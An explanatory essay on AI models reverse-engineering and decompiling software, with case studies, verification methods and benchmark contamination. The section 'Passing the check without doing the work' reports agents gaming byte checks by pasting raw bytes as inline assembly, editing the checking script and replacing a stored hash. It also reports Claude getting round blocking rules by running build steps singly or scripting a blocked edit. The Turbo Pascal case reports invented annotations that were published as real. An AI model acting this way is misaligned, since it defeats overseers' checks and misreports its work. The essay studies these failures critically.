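In *AI Can't Recreate Thrust (But It Can Help You Understand It)*, Randall (2026) casually asked Claude to recreate Thrust for the browser and got what he calls "slop". Thrust is a 1986 game for the BBC Micro, a British home computer, in which the player steers a ship through caverns against gravity and momentum. He then had the AI work from the game's assembly code for the 6502, the BBC Micro's processor, which went much better. The code showed, for example, that the game stores its physics in a format called Q7.8. Each number has a sign, seven bits for the whole part and eight for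 the fraction, so 1.5 becomes 384 and the smallest possible change is 1/256. A programmer who knew only that the ship has momentum would have no reason to choose those steps, and the ship would handle differently.

Comparing the two attempts gives some evidence that Claude was reading the code. Thrust is a well-known game and Claude had probably read about it, but what it had learned wasn't enough to make a good copy without the assembly. However, this is only one game, and Randall put much more work into the second attempt himself.

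### Two finds in very old machine code

In March 2026 Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a program he had written for the Apple II in May 1986. The program, Enhancer, extends the computer's BASIC language so that commands such as GOTO, which normally need a fixed line number, can take a variable or a formula instead. According to Slashdot's *Claude AI Finds Bugs In Microsoft CTO's 40-Year-Old Apple II Code* (2026), Claude decompiled the machine code and found several faults. In one of them, Enhancer looks up a line number without checking whether the line exists. If a BASIC program tries to read its stored data from line 500 and there is no line 500, Enhancer silently moves on to the next line, or past the end of the program, instead of stopping with an error.

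Russinovich wrote the program, so he was well placed to judge the findings. He concluded from them that an era of automated vulnerability discovery is beginning. Readers on Slashdot pointed out that the target was only about 120 bytes of Apple II code, written for one of the most thoroughly documented processors ever made. One of them compared it to correcting a short paragraph of English and then expecting an epic poem in Etruscan. Another replied that a model should find modern processors easier, since it has seen so much more code for them. Both arguments are reasonable, and a test on so little code can't settle which is right.

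The most informative comment came from a reader called caseih, who found the original code and tried to repeat the result. GLM, a Chinese model, disassembled the program and made some sense of it, but neither it nor Claude Opus 4.6 found the bugs. Claude reported a different bug that would have stopped the program's published example from working, but the example worked. When caseih showed it Russinovich's list, Claude confirmed the missing check and explained why it mattered. This doesn't prove that Russinovich's result was a fluke. The prompts may have differed, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. But as far as Slashdot's readers could tell, the same model found the faults for Russinovich and missed them for caseih, even though the program was small.

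The other case from that month was a public failure. Turbo Pascal 3.02 is a 1980s program that fits a text editor and a compiler into 39,731 bytes, and it has been free to download since 2000. In *Turbo Pascal 3.02A, deconstructed*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude, in an ordinary chat, to find a copy and explain it. After four short prompts, he had an attractive interactive map of 17 labelled segments, with assembly and readable code for each. As a precaution, he had a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, check the files for anything obviously invented. It found nothing, and he published the map.

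Four days later he added a correction. A Hacker News user called rep_lodsb, who knows assembly language well, had read the annotations and found that some of the code wasn't in Turbo Pascal. In one snippet, the compiler loaded the value E8 so that it could write it out. This is plausible, because E8 is the first byte of a common x86 call instruction that compilers constantly produce. But loading E8 into the register the snippet used takes the two bytes B0 E8, and rep_lodsb searched the file for them and didn't find them. Another routine ended with an instruction that removes one extra byte from the stack, where a program keeps its return addresses. Values go onto the stack two bytes at a time, so the program would have lost track of where to return.

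When Willison gave the criticism to Claude, it agreed and estimated the invented part at roughly half the binary. That estimate is not very trustworthy, because Claude had agreed so readily with Schulman. The byte search is more reliable, since anyone with a copy of the file can repeat it in a few seconds. But it needed someone who knew what to search for, and the second model had not come up with it.

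### Commercial software and malware

Reverse engineering has more practical use on current programs whose makers keep the source private than on the old games that are popular in demonstrations. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, described how it uses Google's Gemini models to explain suspicious programs to its users. Full decompiler output for a Mac program is often too long for any model, and processing it would be too slow and expensive at VirusTotal's volume. The service sends Gemini only the parts likely to be informative: the points where execution starts, the system functions the program uses, readable text, and summaries of selected functions. This resembles what Claude did with MAKEDBF, but VirusTotal does it deliberately and more carefully. The method suits a service that has to sort huge numbers of files, and it doesn't try to recover everything a program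 does.

Security firms have tried harder targets. Calif's *Using IDA to Find Bugs in IDA (with Claude)*, written in the voice of the model, describes how the firm had Claude look for flaws in IDA Pro after it had broken into radare2 and Ghidra's server. Anthropic published impressive results on finding vulnerabilities in general with its model Mythos. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called them a "highlight reel" because Anthropic hadn't said how often the model raised false alarms.

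The most ambitious rebuilding project came in November 2026 from the security company Intezer. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Intezer's agents worked on three programs: the chat application Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that gives attackers hidden access to a computer. The agents had the programs as shipped and the vendors' documentation. Intezer required the new code to be readable enough to maintain, as clean as a human programmer's code, free of bundled third-party libraries, able to compile from only what the agents had written, and identical in behavior to the original.

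Intezer considered the backdoor the hardest of the three. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, made the engineering decisions, and another model, Kimi K3, filled three supporting roles. They wrote about 3,100 lines of source code. The rebuilt file is 296,960 bytes, compared with 291,840 for the original, and imports exactly the same system functions. BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two binaries, matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two files 92.8% similar.

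These numbers are less impressive than they sound. The rebuilt file has 1,072 functions, but 3,100 lines of source would leave fewer than three lines for each, and real functions are seldom that short. Most of the functions probably come from the standard library that a compiler adds to almost any program. Those would match almost regardless of what the agents wrote, provided they used a similar compiler. The 92.8% also measures only structure, which Intezer's researchers acknowledge when they write, "That is a statement about shape." In the shop function, changing the byte `0a` to `0b` leaves the jumps and calls as they were but moves the discount from eleven items to twelve, so a customer who buys eleven items pays 110 coins instead of 99.

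Intezer checked behaviour separately. Its harness compared each rebuilt function with the original in a readable intermediate form produced by the disassembler Binary Ninja. A comparison like this could catch the wrong discount, but comparing code function by function is a different test from running both backdoors and watching what they do.

Slack was a different kind of job because the client's code is minified. A tool has shortened the names and removed the spacing to make the files smaller, but loops, conditions and text survive. The client was difficult because of its size: it has more than 500,000 functions, most of them from other people's libraries, which Claude had to identify. Slack's server runs on Slack's own machines, where the agents couldn't access it, so they wrote a substitute based on the documentation and on network traffic from the real app. The copy worked well enough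 for the researchers to add text autocompletion with a small local model. That is a good sign that the code is maintainable, which was one of the five conditions, but it is weak evidence about code recovered from a stripped binary.

The copy of Finder, a 25.8-megabyte program, was incomplete. Zorz lists gaps in the handling of files stored online, in sync status, and in actions that depend on other parts of macOS, so the copy fails the fifth condition. Intezer published neither the time nor the cost for any of the three, so vendors can't tell whether a hobbyist could do this or only a company with a large budget. Such work can be very expensive. One developer's attempt to recover the source of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 used more than 500 billion tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

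### Xenon 2

Later in November 2026, *From 8086 to AI* (Astbury, 2026) described how Astbury rebuilt Xenon 2, a space shooter from 1989, using the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. He had no source code, only the 1993 PC version, which consisted of a 123,496-byte DOS program and its graphics and level files. He wanted the game to run in a browser as ordinary JavaScript, without an emulator to imitate the old PC. Astbury warns that "decompiling" is only a convenient word for this, since nothing converted the program automatically. The work included disassembling the machine code and identifying the routines and data structures.

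The rebuilt Xenon 2 is online, so anyone who remembers the original can compare the two. The game is a poor test of what the model can do with unfamiliar code, because people have had more than thirty years to write about it, and the model may have seen what they wrote. The graphics and level files also show what the game should look like, so the model only has to work out from the code how it moves.

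Astbury then had AI models play the finished game. Some local models didn't steer, and one ship was stuck against a rock for several minutes, but a model eventually defeated a boss. These results are about game-playing and shouldn't count for or against the reverse engineering.

### The cases side by side

A few other game projects try to produce source code that compiles to exactly the original bytes, which gives them a much stricter test. Willison's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes one such project, for the Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2. None of the cases in the table used that test. The last column lists the main information a reader would still need to judge each result.

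| Target | Starting material | Grounds for calling it a success | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACHEL.EXE | Visual Basic program | The Python copy ran | The original file, for others to test |
| MAKEDBF.EXE | Readable text, including a help screen | Correct output on several examples | The original source |
| regress3.exe | Readable text, then hints, then a trimmed disassembly | A test run, then comparison with the source | Any basis for "75-80% accurate" |
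| Crimsonland | Stripped binary and the running game | Automatic comparison with the original | The agents' share of the work |
| Enhancer | About 120 bytes of 6502 code | Its author accepted the findings | How often the model finds the same bugs |
| Turbo Pascal | Free 39,731-byte program | A second model saw no fault; a human reader did | An independent count of the invented code |
| TinyTurla-NG | Backdoor sample | Similar structure, function-by-function comparison | Time, cost, and the match rate without library code |
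| Slack | Minified client, documentation, network traffic | It ran and accepted a new feature | Time and cost |
| Finder | 25.8-megabyte program | Partial copy with known gaps | Time, cost and the absent features |
| Xenon 2 | DOS program, graphics and level files | Playable in a browser | The original source |

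## How can anyone tell that the recovered code is right?

The annotated map of Turbo Pascal satisfied the person who published it and passed a second model's review, although parts of it described code that isn't in the program. Wrong answers that look right can pass many checks on recovered code. The strictest check is to compile the recovered code and compare the result with the original byte for byte, but this takes a lot of work and isn't possible for some kinds of reverse engineering.

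One small mistake is enough to show the differences. Suppose an agent misreads the shop function's threshold, as in the earlier example, and nobody corrects it:

```c
int order_price(int quantity)
{
    if (quantity >= 10)
        return quantity * 9;
    return quantity * 10;
}
```

### Checks that the wrong code passes

The agent can explain this code convincingly, because "orders of ten or more get a tenth off" is an ordinary pricing rule, and arguably a more natural one than the real rule. To find out whether the explanation is true, a reader has to check it against the machine code.

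If the original source is available, researchers can measure how similar the recovered code is to it. One common measure counts the single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Here only the equals sign has to change in a function of about 110 characters, so the texts are more than 99% alike. The earlier correct version, with the name `bulk_price` and a single multiplication, would score much lower, so textual similarity ranks the wrong function above the right one.

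Both versions also compile. A compiler checks that the code follows the rules of the language, but it can't compare the code with the original program. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification* (2026) cites an April 2026 preprint in which methods that aimed only at compilation got 99–100% of their output to compile, but only 32–42% to run correctly. Feedback from running the code raised the share that ran correctly to 43–50%.

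Running the code is a better test if someone picks the right inputs. Orders of 1, 5 and 20 items cost 10, 50 and 180 coins in both versions. These three tests execute every line and take both branches, so a tool that measures test coverage would report 100%. Only an order of ten items reveals the mistake, because it costs 90 coins instead of 100. A hundred tests with order sizes picked at random from 1 to 1,000 will all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

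An experienced tester would try 9, 10 and 11, because mistakes are common around thresholds. That is harder in a function with dozens of thresholds, and some mistakes occur elsewhere. The blog Hooked on Mnemonics Worked for Me lists mistakes that broke models' attempts to reproduce decryption code, often after the models had found the right functions and interpreted the main loop correctly. One is adding 32-bit numbers as if they were 64-bit. If the original adds 3,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 in 32 bits, the sum wraps round to 705,032,704. Code that widens the numbers to 64 bits first gets 5,000,000,000, but it matches the original when the numbers are small.

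The value of a test also depends on where its expected answers come from. If an agent concludes that the discount starts at ten items, it will write a test with 90 coins as the expected price for ten, and its code will pass even if that conclusion is wrong.

### Running both programs

The original program can supply the expected answers instead, as it did for the script that tried orders of 1 to 30 items and for banteg's rewrite of Crimsonland. A script can then try millions of inputs, because nobody has to know the right answer for each one.

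A side-by-side comparison could even cover every possible input to the shop function. The function takes one 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, so testing them all at a hundred million calls per second would take 43 seconds. With two such inputs, it would take about 5,800 years. For most functions, the comparison can therefore cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

The script must also compare everything the function does. If the shop function added each sale to a running total in memory, a recovered version could return the right price but leave the total unchanged. CodeReport Global recommends starting both versions from identical copies of the program's state, then comparing the final state, files written, network requests and errors as well as the returned value. It cites a comment from a programmer who runs both functions in a simulator and compares every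 access to memory. This catches more mistakes, but it can reject a correct rewrite that reads memory in a different order.

### Matching the bytes

Matching decompilation avoids the sampling problem by checking that the recovered code compiles to the same machine code as the original, instead of comparing behaviour. First, someone has to find the compiler that built the original, with the right version and settings. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, a newsletter article, describes this search for the Game Boy Advance game Klonoa: Empire of Dreams. The game came out in July 2001, which ruled out two popular compilers for the console released in November 2001 and April 2002. The person decompiling the game tried agbcc, a variant of the free compiler GCC used for many of the console's games, and kept it when simple functions compiled to matching machine code.

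The wrong shop function fails this check. For whole numbers, "10 or more" means the same as "more than 9", so the compiler would normally produce `83 ff 09` where the original has `83 ff 0a`. The other fourteen bytes are the same. The check reveals the error without anyone having to think of trying ten items. If all fifteen bytes matched, the processor would be running the same instructions, so the two functions would behave identically for every input.

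Addresses need an exception because a call instruction contains the location of the function it calls, which depends on how the rest of the file is laid out. A checker that works on one function at a time has to ignore the address itself and confirm that both versions refer to the same thing.

Correct code can fail a byte check. The `bulk_price` version gives the right price for every order, but it first sets a price of 9 or 10 and then multiplies once. A compiler would probably keep that structure and produce different instructions from the original, so the bytes wouldn't match.

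Partial matches are therefore hard to interpret. The wrong function matches 14 of 15 bytes, or 93%, while the correct rewrite would match far fewer. Lewis, in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, describes the same problem with a permuter, a tool that makes random small edits to source code and keeps those that raise the match percentage. An edit that deletes a necessary function call can raise the percentage because the remaining instructions line up better. Claude then built on these edits as if they were progress, and Lewis removed the tool.

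Recovered code may compile to exactly the right bytes and still explain little. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis shows a short function that reads a number, replaces it with four if it is lower, and passes it to another function. The C code compiles to the right bytes, but readers can't tell from it what the number represents or why it must be at least four. Models also produce matches full of `goto` statements and raw memory offsets. Lewis writes that these offer little advantage over the original assembly.

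### Snowboard Kids

Chris Lewis started a matching decompilation of Snowboard Kids 2, a Nintendo 64 racing game, in September 2024. At first Lewis tried each function by hand and turned to a Claude agent when stuck. The agent had a script that compiled its C code, compared the result with the original and printed a match percentage. Lewis told the agent to make one small change at a time, because when it tried to fix everything at once and the percentage fell, there were too many possible causes.

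By late 2025 Claude was working through the game without supervision. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, also by Lewis, explains the loop. A script picks the easiest remaining function and starts Claude Opus 4.5, which tries to match it, saves a successful result and exits. If Claude makes no progress after about ten attempts, it is supposed to record the function as too difficult. Then the script starts again with the next function. Lewis first estimated difficulty with a rough formula:

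score = instructions + 3 × branches + 2 × calls + 2 × labels + stack size

Labels are the places that jumps lead to, and the stack size is how much temporary memory the function reserves. The shop function would score 12, for seven instructions, one branch and one label. After a few hundred successes and failures, Lewis fitted the weights to the results instead and found that the stack size was almost no help in predicting them.

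In three weeks the loop achieved more than Lewis had in the previous three months, and the share of the code that was matched soon rose from around 25% to 58%. After the easy functions ran out, Lewis changed the script to prefer functions that resembled ones already matched, so that Claude could use the finished code as an example. The share then reached about 75%. Most successful matches took no more than 28 attempts, but one took 87. In early January 2026, 157 functions remained unmatched. Claude gave up almost immediately on those with more than 1,000 instructions, and did badly on graphics and on matrix and vector calculations.

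Lewis reports in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that the project reached 100% with help from newer models and several experienced people, especially on the last ten functions. Lewis considers the community's help more important than any model. TechSpot describes AI as largely finishing the last stretch of projects that volunteers had spent five or six years on, but in this project the agents were most useful in the middle and most needed people's help at the end.

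Decompiling the first Snowboard Kids took 84 days, compared with 596 for the sequel, according to Lewis (2026), in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*. Experts stepped in on about 4.8% of the saved changes that produced matches. Better models account for some of the speedup, but Lewis also had nearly two years of practice by then and warns against giving the models all the credit.

### Sixty functions chosen in advance

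A project's percentage depends on which functions are left, so it doesn't measure the model's success rate. gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* describes a test on a fixed set of 60 functions, half from Sonic Advance 3 for the Game Boy Advance and half from Animal Forest for the Nintendo 64. The developer sorted each game's functions into easy, medium and hard using a formula based on Lewis's, and took ten from each group.

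Every function went first to m2c, a decompiler that doesn't use a language model, and to a permuter. If they didn't produce a match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got up to twelve attempts. Claude could submit C code but couldn't change the project or the check. The prompt contained m2c's attempt, the relevant type definitions and up to five similar functions that people or models had already decompiled.

The developer ran the pipeline on all 60 functions three times, and it matched 74% of them on average. The outcome was the same every time for 53 functions, of which 41 always matched and 12 never did. The other seven matched in some runs. The success rate was 68% counting only the functions that matched every time, and 80% counting those that matched at least once.

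The 74% is the score for the whole pipeline, not for Claude alone. In Animal Forest, m2c matched four functions per run by itself, and the permuter finished three or four more, mostly from Claude's code. In Sonic Advance 3, neither tool matched anything without Claude. Time limits also lowered the score. During the third Sonic run, Anthropic's service slowed from 57 to 11 tokens per second, and some functions failed because Claude ran out of time. Sixty functions from two games is a small sample, and the developer had excluded functions the tools couldn't process.

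The developer's next project, Klonoa, was a whole game. By the time of the article, 51% of its code bytes had matching source, some of it written by hand by another contributor. Before any matching could start, Claude and Ghidra had to find where each of the 663 functions begins and ends. A mistake here makes matching impossible. If a function is wrongly split in two, for example, the first half has no return instruction and runs straight into the second. No ordinary C function compiles to that, so the byte check will keep failing because the boundary is wrong, whatever source the model writes.

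### How a byte check rescued Modern Warfare 2

Maurice Heumann's project shows most clearly what an exact check changes, because it ran for a month without one. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes an attempt to decompile a game into readable C++ source that behaves like the original. It doesn't name the game, but Tom's Hardware identifies it as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009. Three agents decompiled functions through a bridge to IDA, and a fourth reviewed their work.

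After four weeks the agents had translated about 80% of the game. The translated version started, showed its menu and loaded maps. Its code was easy to read but wrong in many places. The agents had misread types and the layout of data, invented some logic and left some out. Where the original read a setting from memory, they had built a lookup table that was orders of magnitude slower.

The reviewer had let this through for two reasons. First, nobody had defined "correct", and Heumann also wanted the game modernised and portable, so a difference from the original might be an improvement. Second, the agents that wrote the code also wrote comments justifying their changes, and the reviewer accepted those comments instead of checking the original. Human reviewers do this too, but comments don't affect the result of a script that compares bytes.

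Heumann's team postponed the modernisation and added such a script. It compiled each reconstructed function with the original compiler and returned a pass or a fail. An agent could keep retrying for hours without a person or another model judging its work. A function that passed stayed correct whatever happened to the functions around it, so more agents could work in parallel without their mistakes accumulating. The project grew from four agents to 17, by TechSpot's count.

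By October 2026, after three months, the source contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched byte for byte. Heumann wrote on X that the game was fully playable. The project used an estimated 600–700 billion tokens; the title of the post gives a lower figure because some logs were lost. According to Tom's Hardware, Heumann estimated the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them.

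The remaining 16% of functions are present but don't match. Some may be correct but compiled differently, like `bulk_price`, and others may be wrong, like the shop function with the wrong threshold. The byte check can't tell these apart, so someone would have to compare their behaviour. The game being playable is only weak evidence that they are correct, because it already loaded maps when much of the code was wrong.

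The before-and-after comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The team changed its goals when it added the check, and the number of agents and the mix of models also changed. But the first month's code had looked finished to the people in charge, and Heumann blamed the lack of a definition of correctness.

### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent that runs for hours against a pass-or-fail check may find a way to pass that nobody wanted. In C, a programmer can insert machine instructions directly, which is called inline assembly. The shop function could then look like this:

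```c
__attribute__((naked)) int order_price(int quantity)
{
    __asm__(".byte 0x83,0xff,0x0a,0x7e,0x04,0x8d,0x04,0xff,"
            "0xc3,0x8d,0x04,0xbf,0x01,0xc0,0xc3");
}
```

The numbers are the original fifteen bytes. The code compiles, matches perfectly and behaves correctly for every order, but it contains no information that wasn't in the binary. According to CodeReport Global, Heumann's agents tried to get past the check with inline assembly. They also edited the checking script to skip their functions. The team moved the check to a separate system that runs after each change and compares the script's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with a stored value.

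Lewis had a similar problem. The Snowboard Kids 2 project used a hash of the original game to confirm that the rebuilt version was identical. When Claude couldn't match a function, it replaced the stored hash with that of its own version, so a build that differed from the original passed the check. Lewis had to undo all the work that followed, and then added rules that block certain actions, including changes to the hash. Lewis found that the rules helped, but Claude got around some of them. When a rule blocked the build command, Claude ran the steps inside it one by one. When another stopped it from editing a file, it wrote a Python script to make the edit.

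In the Klonoa project, Claude modified a copy of the agbcc compiler so that it turned Claude's C code into the right bytes. The developer accepted this at first because such an early game could plausibly have used an older, unknown version of the compiler. People with more decompilation experience rejected both the modified compiler and Claude's habit of specifying which processor register should hold each variable. Claude had said that ordinary C couldn't produce the original's order of registers.

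Not all of this is clearly cheating, since people use some of the same tricks. The finished Snowboard Kids 2 source still contains a few pieces of inline assembly that force variables into particular registers. Lewis says that the game would work the same without them but would no longer match the original, and hopes to remove them. An instruction that nudges the compiler still leaves the rest of the function readable, unlike a function replaced by fifteen copied bytes. Both pass a byte check, so a project also has to restrict what the source may contain or have someone read it.

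The percentage can also mislead people. The website decomp.dev tracked the progress of matching projects until October 2026, when its administrator, known as Encounter, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes Encounter's complaint that AI had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game". The progress bar had motivated volunteers when each fraction of a percent took real effort. Now some people were using tokens just to raise the number, or copying an unfinished project and having a model complete it. Encounter agreed that models can greatly speed up the work with guidance and code review.

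### When no exact check exists

Many reverse engineers don't need matching source code. A malware analyst, for example, needs an explanation of what a program steals and where it sends the data. Success at matching decompilation is uncertain evidence of how well a model would do this work, because matching has an exact check, which makes a low success rate good enough. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting a function right on each independent attempt, it has a 79% chance of at least one success in thirty attempts, and the check can be used to identify a successful one. An analyst who has no check and takes the first answer will be right 5% of the time.

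Real attempts aren't independent, so this overstates the benefit of retrying. In the 60-function test, nearly half of Claude's matches came on the first attempt, and a function that had failed three times had only about a one-in-four chance of ever matching. Claude also submitted code identical to an earlier attempt 49 times. The first-attempt matches suggest Claude often read the assembly well rather than finding the answer by chance, though it had m2c's draft and similar finished functions to work from.

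Matching can also make a model look worse than it is, since it demands a skill that an analyst rarely needs. Lewis writes that understanding what a function did generally wasn't the hard part in the first Snowboard Kids. In the sequel, there was one function of only 86 instructions that Lewis and Claude could not match for months. Lewis knew that it calculated an inverse square root, and knowing that would have been enough for most purposes.

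Some feedback is usually available. While exploring Klonoa in an emulator, Claude reported a minigame hidden on the screen for deleting saved data. The developer suspected that Claude had made it up, but anyone could check by pressing the right buttons, and the minigame was there after 25 years. An analyst can likewise run malware in an isolated machine and watch where it connects. But running a program only tests the behaviour the analyst triggers, so it can't confirm that the program does nothing else.

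The first month of Heumann's project is a warning about what agents may produce without a strict check, but it doesn't show that they always need one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the challenges in SRE-Bench on a single attempt, with the graders hidden from it, according to company figures cited in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026).

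## Does the model analyse the program or recognise it?

An automatic check can show that an answer is right, but not how the model got it. A model trained on a program's source code may be able to reproduce much of it after seeing a few telltale strings in the binary. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab that helped build SRE-Bench, warns that the score then "measures memory rather than capability". Most runs probably involve both recall and analysis, which makes the two hard to separate.

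### How a test gets into the training data

Contamination is the presence of a test item, or something that gives it away, in a model's training data. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), a study of language models for code, distinguishes four cases: the model has seen only a test item's input, only its expected output, both separately, or both as a pair. In decompilation, the input is the binary and the output is the source. Public repositories usually contain source without a disassembly, so the output-only case is probably the most common. A published solution to a security puzzle is closer to a pair, because it often shows the decompiled code next to the answer.

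A model can recognise a program without having seen that exact version. Suppose the shop from the earlier example put its source code online, then changed the discount to start above twelve items instead of ten and kept the new version private. An agent gets the new binary, finds the text "Your total is" and remembers the old source. If it writes out that source, the code will be almost entirely right, including the original names, but will charge the wrong price for 11 or 12 items. Readers would find the code convincing because the shop's own programmers wrote it.

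Fan documentation can have the same effect. If a wiki gives the damage formula for a game, a model can supply the formula without finding it in the binary, and it will repeat any mistake the wiki's editors made.

### Looking for memory directly

Benkraouda and colleagues tested whether models had memorised puzzles by giving them only each puzzle's description, without the binary or any tools. The answer to each puzzle is a flag, a secret string hidden in the program. On picoCTF, a set of mostly easy public puzzles, Claude Opus 4.7 gave 7.4% of the flags exactly, almost certainly from memory. GPT-5 gave no complete flag, but 25.9% of its answers shared at least four consecutive characters with the right one. That is weaker evidence of memory, because a flag may contain ordinary words that a model could guess from the description. On NYU-CTF, a harder set, no model gave a complete flag and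 at most 3.3% of answers matched in part.

A model that can't recite a solution from the description might still remember it when it sees the code. Benkraouda and colleagues therefore took puzzles that a model had already solved, renamed them or paraphrased their descriptions, and ran the model again. On picoCTF the success rate fell by at most 5 points. On NYU-CTF it fell by about 8 points for Opus 4.7 and by 25 to 30 for GPT-5. The researchers conclude that the models rely partly on surface cues but also analyse the code.

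The drops may have little to do with memory. The models had solved the selected puzzles in a single attempt, and some of those successes were probably lucky. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each puzzle, it will solve only about 70% of its earlier successes on a second run, even if the puzzles are unchanged. Luck would also explain why the bigger drops came on the harder set, where the first test had found almost no memory. The binaries also stayed the same when the names and descriptions changed, so a model that recognised the code itself would still recognise it.

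In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 Ghidra's output for 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones written for the study and kept private, and asked it to replace placeholders such as `local_c` with descriptive names. Asjad then scrambled the placeholders, so that the same variable might appear as `param_1` in one line and `local_10` in the next, and repeated the request. Nobody can follow a value through code like that, but the model's names were about as close to the original programmer's as before. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same result.

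Memory of these particular functions can't be the whole explanation, because no model had seen the new ones. With normal input, Sonnet's names for the new functions scored 0.072 above chance on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.110 for the textbook functions. Good synonyms that Asjad chose by hand would score roughly 0.17 to 0.20 above chance. The scrambling left the operations and constants unchanged. If a function compares each character with a, e, i, o and u, `vowel_count` is an easy guess whatever the variables are called. Asjad acknowledges this explanation and warns that the study could miss a change as large as 0.056, which is most of the 0.072 margin on the new functions.

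The experiment is better evidence about how much to trust readable output. A language model judging the rewritten code rated it close to the top of the scale even when the input made no sense. Descriptive names are therefore poor evidence that the model that rewrote the code had followed it.

### One task, three compressors

Spence and colleagues compared a familiar program with two new ones on their task of writing a missing decompressor. They built each program in eight ways, using every combination of three choices: with or without optimisation, with or without names, and with library code inside the file or loaded separately. None of the builds had added protection, and each was worth up to six points.

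The first program was a new compressor of about 1,100 lines. The second was a public gzip encoder in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines. The third was RevCompress, a large new program from SRE-Bench, whose file-format programs have 12,000 to 21,000 lines, depending on the language.

| Program | Model | Builds fully solved | Average score | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
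| Small, new | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | 6.00 | $0.90 | 4.5 min |
| Small, new | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | 6.00 | $1.60 | 7.0 min |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | 6.00 | $2.19 | 9.9 min |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | 6.00 | $2.78 | 10.8 min |
| RevCompress | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | 5.62 | $31.45 | 94.6 min |
| RevCompress | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | 3.75 | $24.37 | 97.4 min |

Neither model could have seen the small program before, yet both solved every build of it for a few dollars at most. Novelty alone therefore doesn't make a task hard, and success on unseen code is weak evidence of skill if the code is tiny.

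RevCompress cost about 9 to 14 times as much as the modified gzip, and 15 to 35 times as much as the small program. Spence and colleagues conclude that a large program made mostly of public code can be as easy as a small private one, because an agent can recognise the code instead of analysing it. This is plausible for gzip, whose decompressor is also public. An agent that recognises the format can start from a decompressor it already knows and look for the differences.

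But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate recognition from program size. A full test would need four programs: small and new, small and public, large and new, and large and public. This comparison has only three, and the paper doesn't give the total size of the modified gzip. Standard gzip also relies on one main compression method, while RevCompress chains several modified ones and adds encryption and error correction. The gzip runs may have been cheap because the models knew the program, or because it is shorter and simpler than RevCompress. Testing a public program as large and intricate as RevCompress, with a similar number of changed lines, would help show which explanation is right. The agents' logs would also help if they show an agent naming gzip early and then checking for differences.

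Eight builds of one program share the same source, so they aren't eight independent tests. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only three points on RevCompress, all in one build, so its success rate barely reflects the program's greater difficulty. For that model, the difference is almost entirely in cost and time. Both models come from OpenAI and did only one type of task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other models or to other tasks, such as analysing malware.

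### Ways to keep a test new

The easiest way to test a model on programs it hasn't seen is to generate them from templates. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) uses twelve small password-checking puzzles, and a generator fills in the passwords and constants. The answers can't have been published before the generator ran. But the templates stay the same and the generator is public, so later models may learn to recognise them. Changing the shop's threshold from 10 to 37 gives a new answer without requiring any new reasoning. The *CrackMeBench* programs are also short, with only 17 to 54 lines of source code.

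CrackMeBench also includes eight public puzzles, whose solutions may be online. All three models did worse on these than on the 12 generated puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the generated puzzles and 3 of the public ones, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 and 2, and Kimi K2 solved 5 and 1. This suggests that exposure alone isn't enough. The results don't rule out that exposure helped, because many of the public programs are bigger and more complicated, and every failed attempt on them reached the five-minute limit.

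Another remedy is to start from public code and alter it. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 432 puzzles built from 48 published encryption algorithms. Spence and colleagues say that 39 of the 48 programs are slight modifications of open-source projects. Chen and colleagues say they spent about 100 hours reimplementing all 48 by hand to reduce contamination. At about two hours per cipher, they could have worked closely from existing code, but the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

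The dispute matters less than it seems because all 48 algorithms are public, so a model that identifies the cipher can write the decryption from memory, whoever wrote the C code. Chen and colleagues count identifying the algorithm as one of the four graded tasks, and they are open about testing knowledge of standard ciphers. Their results measure that knowledge fairly, but they are weak evidence of how models would handle an unpublished cipher.

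Hiding the names in public code is weaker still. In *REBENCH*, Won, Ma and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of functions and variables in widely used open-source projects with labels such as `VAR1`. They also removed duplicate functions, so that a model given extra training on part of the collection wouldn't be tested on the same code. Neither step can undo what a model read in its original training, and a model is more likely to have read popular projects. In their worked example, messages such as "Enter two integers" also stay in the code, and similar text may be enough to identify a real program.

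Researchers can also test a model on material published after its training data ends. This takes little effort, but the test goes out of date with each new model. Benkraouda and colleagues also point out that the old and new puzzles are different. If a model scores 60% on the old ones and 40% on the new ones, it may have remembered some of the old answers, or the new puzzles may just be harder.

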